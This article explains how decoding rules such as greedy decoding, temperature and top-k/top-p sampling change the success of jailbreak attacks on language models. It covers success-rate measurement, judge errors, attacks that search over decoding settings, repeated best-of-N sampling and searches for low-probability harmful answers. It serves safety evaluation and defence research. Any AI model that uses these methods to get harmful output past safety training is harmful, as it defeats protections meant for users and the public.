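# Does deterministic decoding make language models easier or harder to attack?

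## Greedy decoding, sampling and what counts as a successful attack

A large language model computes how likely each token in its vocabulary, a word or piece of a word, is to come next in a text. A separate procedure, the decoding rule, uses these probabilities to choose one token and add it to the text. The two steps repeat until an end marker is chosen or the answer reaches a length limit. Greedy decoding always chooses the most probable token, so in principle the same prompt always gets the same answer. Sampling draws each token at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one try and a full answer on the next.

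AI companies train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons, and attackers look for inputs that get past this training. The decoding rule affects how often attackers succeed and how reliably a successful input works again. Researchers disagree about whether greedy decoding helps attackers or defenders.

### From scores to tokens

For each possible next token a model first computes a raw score, known as a logit. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, and the temperature T controls how strongly differences in score count. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give the formula, here with s for the score:

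P(token i) = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

The sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary and makes the probabilities add up to 1. A token that scores one point higher than another is e^(1/T) times as probable, which is 2.7 times at T = 1, 7.4 times at T = 0.5 and 1.6 times at T = 2. Temperature therefore changes how much more probable one token is than another, but not their ranking. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software treats "temperature 0" as greedy decoding, which is the formula's limit as T approaches 0.

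The table below shows invented scores for the first token of a reply to a request that a model should refuse. It uses five tokens in place of a real vocabulary of tens of thousands. "I" and "Sorry" begin refusals, and the other three begin compliant answers. The top-k and top-p columns use T = 1.

| First token | Score | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 2 | Greedy | Top-k (k = 2) | Top-p (p = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
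| I | 4 | 63.6% | 86.5% | 42.9% | 100% | 73.1% | 66.5% |
| Sorry | 3 | 23.4% | 11.7% | 26.0% | 0 | 26.9% | 24.5% |
| Sure | 2 | 8.6% | 1.6% | 15.8% | 0 | 0 | 9.0% |
| Here | 1 | 3.2% | 0.2% | 9.6% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| To | 0 | 1.2% | under 0.1% | 5.8% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, drops the rest and rescales what remains. Top-p sampling adds up token probabilities, starting with the most probable, and keeps tokens until the total reaches p. In the example, the running total is 63.6%, then 87.0%, then 95.7%, so three tokens are enough to reach 90%. Rescaling then raises their probabilities slightly, with "Sure" going from 8.6% to 9.0%. Temperature affects how many tokens top-p keeps. At T = 2 the distribution is flatter and it takes four tokens to reach 90%, so "Here" is kept as well.

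The compliant openings together have a chance of about 2% at T = 0.5, 13% at T = 1 and 31% at T = 2. Greedy decoding never produces them, but only because a refusal is the most likely opening. If an attacker finds a wording that makes "Sure" slightly more likely than "I", greedy decoding produces the compliant opening every time, while sampling still begins a refusal in a large share of tries. The first token also does not determine the whole answer, since a model can open with "Sure" and then decline.

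Holtzman and colleagues devised top-p to improve the quality of generated text, without safety in mind. When they searched for highly probable text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the output became repetitive. When they sampled from the full distribution, it became incoherent, because tens of thousands of individually improbable tokens together have substantial probability. In practice, people combine the rules. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran two open models at T = 0.8 with k = 40 and p = 0.9. Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, uses 0.8 as its default temperature.

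### The best token and the best answer

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the ones before it. Greedy decoding chooses the most probable token at each step. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* that this only approximates the most probable answer, because a slightly less probable token now may lead to much more probable ones later. In an example from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), greedy search produces the sequence A, B, C, end. Choosing C as the second token instead, at a probability of only 0.3, leads to A, C, B, end, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.054, higher than that of the greedy sequence.

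It is infeasible to check every possible answer of a realistic length, so the usual improvement on greedy decoding is beam search, which extends several candidate texts at once. In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) built an exact search for translation models and found that beam search missed the best-scoring translation for more than half of the sentences. The best-scoring translation was often an empty string, so a perfect search would have made the translations worse.

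Greedy decoding compares single tokens, but a refusal can begin in many ways. Suppose the first token is "Sure" with probability 40%, "I" with 35% and "Sorry" with 25%, and the last two begin refusals. Greedy decoding then opens with "Sure", although 60% of sampled answers would open with a refusal. The greedy answer need not be the model's most probable answer, or even the most common kind of answer.

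### Three things called deterministic

The word "deterministic" causes trouble in this debate because writers apply it to three separate parts of the system.

Greedy decoding is mathematically deterministic because it involves no random draw. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from whether the arithmetic on the hardware is deterministic. Computers round the results of additions, and the rounding depends on the order in which a chip adds the numbers. In the paper's example, a model gives two candidate words probabilities of 0.500 and 0.499. A tiny numerical change swaps the two, so greedy decoding picks the other word and the rest of the text may change. Temperature 0 can therefore still give varying answers on a busy service. According to a post by the company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by Willison (2025), this happens mainly because the number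 of requests a server processes together changes with its load.

The remaining sense of "deterministic" is sampling with a fixed seed. A computer's random draws normally come from a pseudorandom generator, whose whole output follows from one starting number, the seed. With the same seed and the same arithmetic, sampling at any temperature gives the same answer again. *LLM-42* (2026) presents an inference system that aims for this kind of determinism, with identical output for any fixed sampling settings.

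A service can easily have some of these properties and lack others. If it decodes greedily on hardware that rounds inconsistently, its answers will usually repeat. Another service might sample with a new seed for each request and store the seeds. Its users see varied answers, but its engineers can reproduce any of them if the arithmetic is stable. Joshi and colleagues also describe a looser goal, distributional reproducibility, under which individual answers may differ but the probability of each kind of answer stays the same. This is almost all a tester needs to measure how often a model misbehaves.

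### Counting successes

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give an answer its safety training should have prevented. To determine whether that has happened, a judge, usually another language model or a simple rule, labels the answer harmful or harmless.

The harmful probability q is the chance that one answer sampled for a given prompt and decoding settings is harmful. It equals the sum of the probabilities of all harmful answers, and testers estimate it by sampling many answers and counting the harmful ones. Greedy decoding with exact arithmetic can produce only one answer to a prompt, so q is either 0 or 1.

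To measure the attack success rate, testers take a set of harmful requests, allow the attack up to K attempts at each, and report the share of requests for which at least one attempt produced a harmful answer. The name is slightly misleading because, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, the rate counts goals reached rather than successful attempts, so a larger K raises it without any improvement in the attack.

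An experiment by Nguyen and colleagues gives an idea of the size of the effect. They compared an attack that repeatedly rewords the request with one that wraps it in a layered fictional scenario. On the open model Vicuna, the rewording attack led by 32 percentage points when it could generate up to 25 answers per request and the fictional-scenario attack only one. When both could generate up to five, the rewording attack trailed by 50 points. The second comparison also cut the rewording attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

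With a single attempt under sampling, the attack success rate estimates the average of q over the test prompts, so models with very different values of q on individual prompts can get the same score. For example, a model with q = 0.2 on every prompt and a model with q = 1 on one prompt in five and q = 0 on the rest would both score about 20%. Repeating a prompt raises the chance of getting at least one harmful answer from the first model, but not from the second.

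The choice of judge can matter more than the number of attempts. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate the request into languages with little training data, using 50 requests and three models. A keyword judge, which counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success, found 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%). A language model that scored the answers for refusal, specificity and persuasiveness found 4 (2.7%). The researchers also read Vicuna's 50 final answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. They could not calculate either judge's error rate because they had no independent human labels, but the keyword judge does not measure harm, since it can count a translation of the request as a success.

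Chouldechova and colleagues put the effect of such errors into a formula. If the true success rate is α, the measured rate will on average be

(true-positive rate) × α + (false-positive rate) × (1 − α)

In their example, two systems are equally vulnerable, with α = 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are nevertheless 60% and 46%, because the judge errs towards "harmful" on one system and towards "harmless" on the other. The same could happen between decoding settings on a single model. High temperatures produce stranger text, and a judge that classifies ordinary answers well may misclassify strange ones. Best-of-many scoring makes this worse, since a single harmless answer misjudged as harmful, out of a hundred, makes the whole request count as a success.

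### What attackers want and what they control

Some attackers need only one harmful answer. Someone who wants working instructions for something dangerous can discard 99 refusals and keep the hundredth reply. Other attackers need an attack that works every time, for instance to publish it for others to use or to plant it in a document that an AI agent will read once. A prompt with q = 0.01 may work well for the first kind of attacker but is nearly useless to the second.

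Published attack methods divide in a similar way. In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) describe one family that searches for a single prompt that works reliably, and another that generates many answers, each with a low chance of success. They argue that an attacker with a fixed computing budget should divide it between improving the prompt and generating more answers.

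Attackers also differ in what they can control. The weakest can change only the prompt, and this has become the normal position on leading commercial models. In its developer guide *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells developers to remove temperature and top-p from their requests unless they have set the model's reasoning effort to "none", a setting that GPT-6 Astra does not offer. It also tells them to remove the options that return token probabilities, so an outsider who wants to know q has to estimate it by querying the model repeatedly. According to Google's documentation, temperature, top-p and top-k are ignored from Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite onwards, and Google plans to have later models return an error. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rejects any non-default temperature or top-p, according to the documentation of LiteLLM, a tool that passes requests on to many companies' models.

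An attacker who controls the decoding settings can raise the temperature, widen top-k and top-p, or switch to greedy decoding to make a result repeatable. Chouldechova and colleagues count such changes as jailbreak attacks in their own right, alongside changes to the prompt. Attackers can still change these settings on open models and on some smaller commercial ones. GPT-6 Luna, for example, supports reasoning effort "none".

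An attacker has even more control with access to the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The attacker can then read every probability, compute which changes to a prompt would make a harmful answer more likely, or retrain the model until it stops refusing. The developer's choice of decoding rule can't protect that copy, because the attacker runs it and picks the rule. The developer's choice matters again only when the attacker tries a prompt found on the open copy against a hosted model.

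### Two claims about determinism

Joshi and colleagues oppose deterministic inference in general, partly because it "makes discovered exploits reliably reproducible once found". If the greedy answer to a prompt is harmful, the prompt will keep working, for anyone who copies it, until the provider changes something. Under sampling it would work only in a share q of tries. The argument assumes stable arithmetic as well as greedy decoding, and it doesn't address how hard it is to find the first success. Failures repeat too, which helps the defender, because an attacker whose prompt has failed once must find a different one.

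Engineers who build repeatable systems value them for accountability. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service for agents that trade, settle bets or take other irreversible actions, and promises that "every inference is reproducible, every deviation is detectable". If two parties distrust each other, either can have an answer recomputed to check whether the stated model produced it. *LLM-42* also cites traceability as a reason for determinism. Joshi and colleagues partly agree. They consider bit-for-bit repeatability extremely valuable for debugging, for testing whether an update has broken something, and for certain scientific audits.

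The claims conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different people repeating the answer. An exploit is reproducible when an outsider can send the same prompt again and get the same result. An audit requires the operator to recreate a past answer, which a stored seed makes possible even for sampled answers. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), a proposal for verifying the behavior of AI agents, defines full reproducibility as getting the same output whenever the context and seed are the same. A provider could therefore use a fresh, secret seed for each request and record it, which would in principle allow replay without giving attackers a result they can count on. This wouldn't work with greedy decoding, which has no random draw to vary, so an attacker can repeat any answer that an auditor can.

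## How decoding settings change the success of a single attempt

An attacker with only one try wants the probability q of a harmful response to be as high as possible. Greedy decoding makes q either 0 or 1, while sampling usually puts it somewhere in between. The better setting for the attacker depends on whether the model was already more likely to refuse or to comply.

### A model with two outcomes

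The simplest case has two possible first tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a compliant answer, and the first token decides the rest. Let m be the refusal's lead, meaning the refusing token's score minus the complying token's score. With two tokens the softmax formula reduces to

q = 1 / (1 + e^(m/T))

Only the ratio m/T matters, so doubling the temperature T has the same effect as halving the lead m. When m is negative, the complying token has the higher score. The table gives the chance of a compliant answer.

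| Refusal's lead m | Greedy | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | under 0.1% | 1.8% | 11.9% |
| 2 | 0 | 1.8% | 11.9% | 26.9% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 26.9% | 37.8% | 43.8% |
| −0.5 | 100% | 73.1% | 62.2% | 56.2% |
| −2 | 100% | 98.2% | 88.1% | 73.1% |
| −4 | 100% | over 99.9% | 98.2% | 88.1% |

Greedy decoding helps the defender when the model is even slightly more likely to refuse than comply, and helps the attacker otherwise. Sampling moves the attacker's chance of success towards 50% in every case, and higher temperatures move it closer. If refusal is more likely, an attacker who can change only the temperature cannot raise that chance above 50%.

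Jailbreak prompts are meant to lower m. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt argued in *Jailbroken* (2023) that many early attacks worked by making a model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse. When m is near 0, a small improvement in the prompt has very different effects under sampling and greedy decoding. Lowering m from 0.1 to −0.1 raises q from 47.5% to 52.5% at T = 1, but from 0% to 100% under greedy decoding.

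The attack success rate averages over many requests, so changes in individual requests can cancel out. Suppose an attack leaves refusal ahead by 2 on nine requests and behind by 2 on the tenth. It then succeeds on 10% of requests under greedy decoding and on 19.5% on average at T = 1. If refusal is instead behind on nine and ahead on one, the rate falls from 90% to 80.5%. If it is ahead on five and behind on five, the rate is 50% at every temperature. Under this model, a higher temperature should therefore help weak attacks, slightly hurt strong ones and make little difference to the average success rate of those in between.

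Raising the temperature makes individual answers less predictable, even when the average success rate stays at 50%. Two answers to the same prompt have different outcomes with probability 2q(1 − q), where q is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. For a lead of 2 in either direction, this probability is zero under greedy decoding, 3.5% at T = 0.5 and 21% at T = 1.

The model's weakest assumption is that the first token determines whether an attack succeeds. A useful harmful answer may run to hundreds of tokens, and sampling can turn it into a refusal or nonsense at any of them. Suppose there are ten points where this could happen, and at each the logit for continuing is 4 higher than the logit for the alternative. The chance of passing all ten is 99.7% at T = 0.5, 83% at T = 1 and 28% at T = 2. A high temperature can therefore make a compliant opening more likely but a complete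 harmful answer less likely.

### What happens when researchers vary the temperature

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, tested three published attacks on Llama-2-7B, an open chat model from Meta, at several temperatures. Their main experiments used 50 requests from AdvBench, a standard list of harmful requests. GPT-4 scored the answers, and only the top score of 10 counted as a success. On 100 test answers, GPT-4's verdicts matched the majority verdict of three human experts 92% of the time, compared with 62% for a keyword judge.

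One of the attacks, LAA, uses the model's token probabilities to improve its prompt. It succeeded on 1 of 50 requests (2%) at T = 0 and 10 of 50 (20%) at T = 1. In the two-outcome model, a refusal lead of about 1.4 on every request would give 20% at T = 1. Park and colleagues conclude that the attack relies partly on the randomness of sampling, and they note that its inventors reported their results at T = 1. For PAIR, an attack in which another language model rewrites the request, success ranged from 0 to 18% with no clear trend.

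The researchers also varied the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. They used short personality descriptions unrelated to safety. At T = 0, these raised LAA's success from 2% to as much as 58%, a far larger change than temperature produced. The differences between system prompts shrank as the temperature rose. With the third attack, AutoDAN, success was 16 to 18% under every system prompt at T = 0, and the differences grew at higher temperatures.

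Both patterns are possible in the two-outcome model. If a system prompt moves the lead from 0.5 to −0.5, the success rate under greedy decoding goes from 0 to 100%, while the chance of success at T = 1 goes from 38% to 62%. If it moves the lead from 4 to 1, the greedy result doesn't change, but the chance at T = 1 rises from 2% to 27%. The model may explain the results, but the researchers did not measure the leads. They suggest that AutoDAN's prompts tightly constrain the greedy answer and that sampling loosens the constraint.

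Other experiments show that the effect varies between models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared T = 0 with T = 0.7, averaging over five random seeds. The higher temperature always raised average harmfulness scores for models built on Llama, but made no discernible difference for those built on Mistral. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024), which mainly concerns random changes to prompts, also found that raising the temperature on its own increased attack success.

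For prompts that models mostly refuse, the two-outcome model predicts that compliance rises with temperature. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), which tested 876 harmful prompts on four models, instead found the lowest compliance, 3.0%, at T = 1. The paper suggests that sampling at this temperature produces less coherent text that does not properly address the request, which would be the long-answer effect described above. If so, compliance was low because the answers were worse, not because the models were better at refusing.

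In the same experiments, repeated answers disagreed much more at higher temperatures. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate at which answers flipped between refusal and compliance rose from 5.1% at T = 0 to 23.6% at T = 1. The flips at T = 0 could come from hardware rounding or an inconsistent judge. *The Great Pretender* (2026) also reports that some models' output varies under greedy decoding. Most prompts in *The Instability of Safety* were stable, and only 14.3% scored below 0.8 on its agreement index. In the two-outcome model, one outcome had a large lead for most prompts, and a minority were close enough to a tie for the random draw to matter.

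The largest of these experiments supports this finding. In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) tested nine models from six families at six temperatures between 0 and 1. They also varied numerical precision across three levels, because companies often store a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory (quantization). A panel of six models judged about 322,000 answers, or about 2,000 for each of the 161 combinations of model, temperature and precision.

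At T = 1, the study's measure of unstable decisions reached 53.0% for vulnerable models, even where the average attack success rate changed only modestly. Storing the weights in four bits left the success rate unchanged or lowered it for seven of the nine models. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, already the weakest model, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. Temperature and four-bit storage did not systematically reinforce each other. For models like these, at least, a developer who tests at full precision and deploys a compressed copy therefore usually has less to worry about than one who tests with greedy decoding and deploys with sampling, because the average success rate would show little of the effect of switching to sampling.

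Temperature matters less when an attack is strong. In *Strong but Brittle*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on open reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering. Between T = 0 and T = 1.6, temperature had only a marginal effect. The strongest attack's success rate stayed high throughout, another's declined slightly, and a third's fluctuated within a narrow band. The two-outcome model predicts roughly this pattern when a prompt puts compliance far ahead of refusal. With a compliance lead of 6, q is 100% under greedy decoding and still 97.7% at T = 1.6. Lowering the temperature would not help the defender against such a prompt, and raising it would make few attempts fail.

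Chen and colleagues' greedy runs also included a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens already used. Such runs involve no random draw, but the penalty can cause them to choose a token other than the model's original highest-scoring one. Two laboratories that both report greedy decoding can therefore get different answers from the same model if their penalty settings differ.

According to *The Great Pretender*, most jailbreak papers neither fix nor report the temperature. Park and colleagues tested three attacks whose original papers used temperatures of 1.0, 0.7 and 0. Without knowing the temperature, a reader could not tell whether LAA works against Llama-2-7B on one request in fifty or one in five.

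### Which answers a setting can reach

Temperature changes how likely each answer is, but every answer remains possible at any temperature above zero. Top-p and top-k remove some answers altogether. In the two-outcome model, top-p sampling with p = 0.9 drops the complying token once the refusing token has at least 90% of the probability. This happens when e^(m/T) is at least 9, or when the refusing token's lead m is at least about 2.2 × T.

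A small change in temperature can make the cut-off remove the complying token entirely. When the refusing token leads by 2 at T = 1, it has a probability of 88.1%, so the cut-off keeps the complying token and q is 11.9%. At T = 0.9 the refusing token has a probability of 90.2%, and q drops to zero. The cut-off can help the attacker just as abruptly, by dropping the refusing token when the complying token leads by the same margin. Top-k sampling with k = 2 would keep both tokens at any lead.

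Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) studied this difference on real models in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*. They define a "jailbreak oracle" as a procedure that takes a model, a prompt, a judge and decoding settings, and determines whether any harmful answer has at least a stated probability. This is easy under greedy decoding because there is only one answer to check. Under top-k sampling with k = 10, there are up to 10²⁰ possible 20-token answers.

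Their program, Boa, approximates an oracle. It first samples ten answers. If none is harmful, it searches through possible continuations, using a judge's scores for unfinished answers to decide where to look next, and stops after ten minutes per prompt. The researchers tested it on 128 harmful requests and reported the share for which it found at least one harmful answer.

The required probability depends on the length of the answer, because any particular long text is extremely improbable. Lin and colleagues used harmless prompts to estimate how probable a typical text of each length is. In most experiments, they accepted a harmful answer if it was at least one ten-thousandth as probable as a typical text of the same length. For example, if a typical 20-token opening has a probability of one in a million, the threshold is one in ten billion. This threshold compares the probabilities of individual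 texts, so it does not give the harmful probability q, which is the total probability of all harmful answers to a prompt, although Lin and colleagues describe it as covering jailbreaks that may appear once in 10,000 answers.

The next table compares the search with plain random sampling that processed the same number of tokens. Each model used fixed settings, usually its defaults.

| Model | Settings | Harmful answer found by sampling | Found by the search |
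|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 (7B) | T = 0.9, p = 0.6 | 91.4% | 95.3% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | T = 0.6, p = 0.9 | 3.9% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | T = 0.6, p = 0.9 | 11.7% | 24.2% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | T = 0.6, p = 0.9 | 10.9% | 13.3% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | T = 1.0, p = 0.95, k = 64 | 32.0% | 34.4% |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | T = 0.6, p = 0.95, k = 20 | 14.1% | 21.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 (32B) | T = 0.7, p = 0.8, k = 20 | 14.1% | 16.4% |
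| Qwen 2.5 (72B) | T = 0.7, p = 0.8, k = 20 | 4.7% | 7.8% |

On Llama 3.1 8B, the decoding rule affected the results far more than the search method did. With the default top-p setting, the program found a harmful answer for 24.2% of requests (31 of 128). With top-k sampling, it found one for more than 90%, whether k was 5, 10 or 20. Lin and colleagues explain that a well-trained model puts most of its probability on refusals, so top-p leaves few alternatives, while top-k keeps k tokens at every step.

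These percentages are a poor guide to whether a single attempt will succeed. In the two-outcome model, a refusal lead of 8 gives the harmful answer a probability of q = 0.03% at T = 1. Top-k with k = 2 keeps that answer, so a thorough search would find it, while top-p with p = 0.9 removes it. The difference between 0.03% and zero hardly matters to someone with one try, but it would matter to someone who could ask thousands of times. The results for Llama 3.1 8B also depend on how improbable an answer is allowed to be. Under the default settings, the program found a harmful answer for 12.5% of requests when the answer had to be at least as probable as a typical text, and for 31.3% when the threshold was one hundred-millionth of that probability.

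The low top-p figure is a minimum because the search ran out of time on 89 of the 128 requests (69.5%). There were only eight requests for which it checked every permitted answer above the threshold and found nothing harmful.

For 30 of the 128 requests, Lin and colleagues found no harmful answer under the default settings but found one under the alternatives they tried. They see this as evidence that developers' safety training has adapted too closely to the default settings. There may be a simpler explanation, based on how top-p works. A model could give a harmful continuation the same small probability whatever settings its developers had in mind, and top-p would remove it while top-k kept it. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require training otherwise identical models with different default settings.

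Safety training can also reduce harmful content among a model's unlikely answers, which makes its safety depend much less on the decoding rule. Lin and colleagues tested a model that had undergone latent adversarial training, in which developers disturb a model's internal activations during training and teach it to behave safely anyway. The program found harmful answers for none of the 128 requests under the default settings and for only three (2.3%) with top-k at k = 5.

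The researchers also ran the program on prompts that existing attacks had produced. On Llama 3.1, greedy decoding gave a harmful answer for 25.0% of one set of attack prompts, while the search found one for 39.1%. For another attack, on Qwen 3, the figures were 13.3% and 46.9%. Lin and colleagues conclude that greedy tests severely underestimate how vulnerable these models are. But the lower figures are accurate for an attacker limited to one greedy answer. In the additional cases the search found, the attack had made a harmful answer possible, but greedy decoding did not produce it.

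### Searching for a setting that works

Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea of attacking a model through its decoding settings in *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*. They left the harmful requests unchanged and tried many values of temperature, top-k and top-p. On open models of the time, this search raised the attack's success rate from 0% to above 95%. It required control over these settings, but no skill in writing prompts and no access to the model's internal calculations.

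The headline figure combines two effects. Some settings may make a harmful answer more likely on each try, but trying many settings also means getting many answers and keeping the worst. Chouldechova and colleagues separated these effects by drawing 49 answers to each prompt from each of 49 decoding settings (2,401 answers per prompt), so they could compare one answer from every setting with 49 answers from a single setting.

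The average success rate of a single answer did not change as the temperature rose, but the spread of success across prompts did. At low temperatures, most prompts almost always failed or almost always worked, while at high temperatures more of them had an intermediate chance of working. The two-outcome model behaves this way when the positive and negative leads balance. The change in spread matters a great deal under best-of-many scoring, because a prompt that never worked before now works occasionally. Much of the gain from searching over settings therefore came from taking more draws under a more random setting.

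The 2023 result is less alarming when an attacker has only one attempt, because finding the right setting takes many. This does not settle whether a higher temperature can make a single answer more likely to succeed, since Park and colleagues measured such a rise for LAA. That attack started at a 2% success rate, with nearly every prompt refused, so a higher temperature could hardly have lowered it.

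### Who chooses the settings

To carry out Huang and colleagues' search, an attacker must be able to change the decoding settings. Attackers can always do this with open models, and in 2023 hosted models commonly allowed it too. Companies have since gradually removed this option from their leading models.

Providers introduced the restrictions in steps. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, Anthropic began to let developers set temperature or top-p but not both. GPT-5 was more restrictive. In the thread *GPT-5 models* on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message rejecting a temperature of 0.2 because the model supports only the default value of 1. Another thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, lists GPT-5.2 as accepting temperature and top-p when its reasoning effort is "none", and reasoning models in general as accepting neither. The *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*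 from OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers' models, lists temperature, top-p and top-k as no longer supported.

Because of the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic restrictions described earlier, an outsider attacking a flagship model in late 2026 mostly has to accept the provider's decoding settings.

Taking control of the temperature away from users does not necessarily make a single attempt less likely to succeed. A provider that fixes the temperature at 1 prevents attackers from raising it, and also from switching to greedy decoding to make a prompt with q = 0.88 work every time. But a prompt that greedy decoding would always refuse, with refusal leading by 2, has a 12% chance of succeeding at this temperature. Compared with fixed greedy decoding, fixed sampling gives attackers more successes on the first try if most attack prompts leave refusal as the most likely response, and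 fewer if most make compliance the most likely. The provider can estimate which case applies from its own traffic and tests, but an outsider sees only the answers.

How a service enforces the restriction also affects research. GPT-5 returned an error for an unsupported temperature, so a tester knew the setting had not taken effect. OpenRouter ignores the setting for Claude 5 Sonnet, as Google does for its recent Gemini models. In those cases, a tester who requests temperature 0 gets an answer produced with the provider's own settings and may mistakenly record it as the result of greedy decoding.

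## What an attacker gains by asking repeatedly

Suppose an attacker needs only one harmful answer, and each answer to a prompt is an independent draw with harmful probability q. One draw is harmless with probability 1 − q, and all k draws are harmless with probability (1 − q)^k. The chance of getting at least one harmful answer is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^k

| q | 1 try | 16 tries | 100 tries | 500 tries | 10,000 tries |
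|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 81.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 14.9% | 63.4% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.6% | 9.5% | 39.4% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | under 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 63.2% |

If each try has a small probability q of succeeding, about 1/q tries give the attacker a 63% chance of at least one success, and about 3/q tries give 95%. A developer who halves q doubles the number of tries needed, which is little protection if the attacker can easily make more tries.

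Temperature matters much more over repeated attempts than in a single one. In the two-outcome model, a refusal lead of 4 gives q = 0.03% at T = 0.5 and 1.8% at T = 1. After 100 tries, the attacker's chance of success is 3.3% at T = 0.5 and 84% at T = 1, but still zero under greedy decoding.

Repeating a prompt gains an attacker nothing under greedy decoding with exact arithmetic, or under sampling with a fixed seed, because q is always 0 or 1. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tested this on commercial models in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. They sent 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, 500 times each at temperature 0. The attack success rate barely rose, although hardware effects made the answers vary slightly.

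Researchers counting attempts can overlook that deterministic decoding gives the same answer to the same prompt each time. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found that part of their own experiment had sent one fixed prompt 100 times at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. Each stored answer was a real model response, so nothing looked wrong, but the 100 attempts amounted to one. They reran the experiment at temperature 1 and recommend checking what share of the answers to each request is distinct.

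### Repeating an unchanged request

The simplest form of the attack needs no jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plainly worded harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, 100 times each, at a temperature of 0.8. With one answer per request, none of their three judges counted any successes. With 100 answers, their language-model judge found a harmful answer for 50% of the requests. The researchers put the figure at about 42% after informally reading the answers themselves.

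The other two judges gave 80% and 100%. The 100% came from the keyword judge, which accepted some incoherent answers. Judge errors accumulate by the same formula as successes. If a judge wrongly labels 1% of harmless answers as harmful, it will mislabel at least one in a set of 100 harmless answers 63% of the time, and the attack will be counted as a success.

These runs used top-p sampling with p = 0.9. In the two-outcome model at this temperature, that cut-off removes the compliant answer once refusal leads by about 1.8, so repeating a request would be as useless as under greedy decoding. The real model still gave harmful answers to roughly half the requests, so a cut-off applied token by token does not reliably remove every harmful answer.

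Zhang and colleagues got a similar result on the newer Llama 3.1 8B. They repeated 100 unchanged HarmBench requests 100 times each at T = 1, without a top-p cut-off, and got at least one harmful answer for 52 of them.

### Why the average rises more slowly

A test set contains some requests that a model almost always refuses and others that it often complies with, so the attack success rate over the whole set rises more slowly than the formula gives for a single prompt with the average q. Suppose half the prompts have q = 1.9% and half have q = 0.1%, for an average of 1%. After 100 tries the attacker has broken 85% of the easier half but under 10% of the harder half, or 47% overall, compared with 63% if every prompt had q = 1%. After 500 tries the overall rate is 70%, compared with 99%. By then the attacker has broken nearly all of the easier half, so further gains must come from the harder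 half.

For any single prompt, the chance that all k attempts fail shrinks exponentially with k. Over a whole test set, however, researchers had observed a power law, in which the share of unbroken requests eventually falls roughly in proportion to k^(−b) for some constant b. With b = 0.3, for example, ten times as many attempts only halve that share. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) proves that the average failure rate follows a power law when the test set contains enough prompts whose chance of success per attempt, q, is close to zero, and that under mild conditions it cannot do so otherwise. The paper's data on commercial models fitted this explanation. The one exception to the power law, Llama 3 8B, fitted it too. Its success rate rose faster because every request in the test set was broken within the permitted number of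 attempts, so there was no group of very hard prompts to slow the average down.

The practical use of such curves is to predict what a determined attacker could achieve from a small test. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that q varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. With parameters α and β, the success rate after many attempts is approximately

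1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × k^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. The parameter α, which describes how many requests have a very small q, controls how fast the remaining failures disappear. From 100 attempts per request, the researchers predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. The obvious alternative is to put each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − q)^k. This missed by 12.0 points, because it treats a request that failed 100 times as one that can never succeed.

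Which of two attacks works better can also depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that uses a specially trained model to write suffixes did better than random changes to letters when each had one try. By 15 tries, the random changes were ahead. At 1,000 tries, they had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for the suffix attack, according to the same judge.

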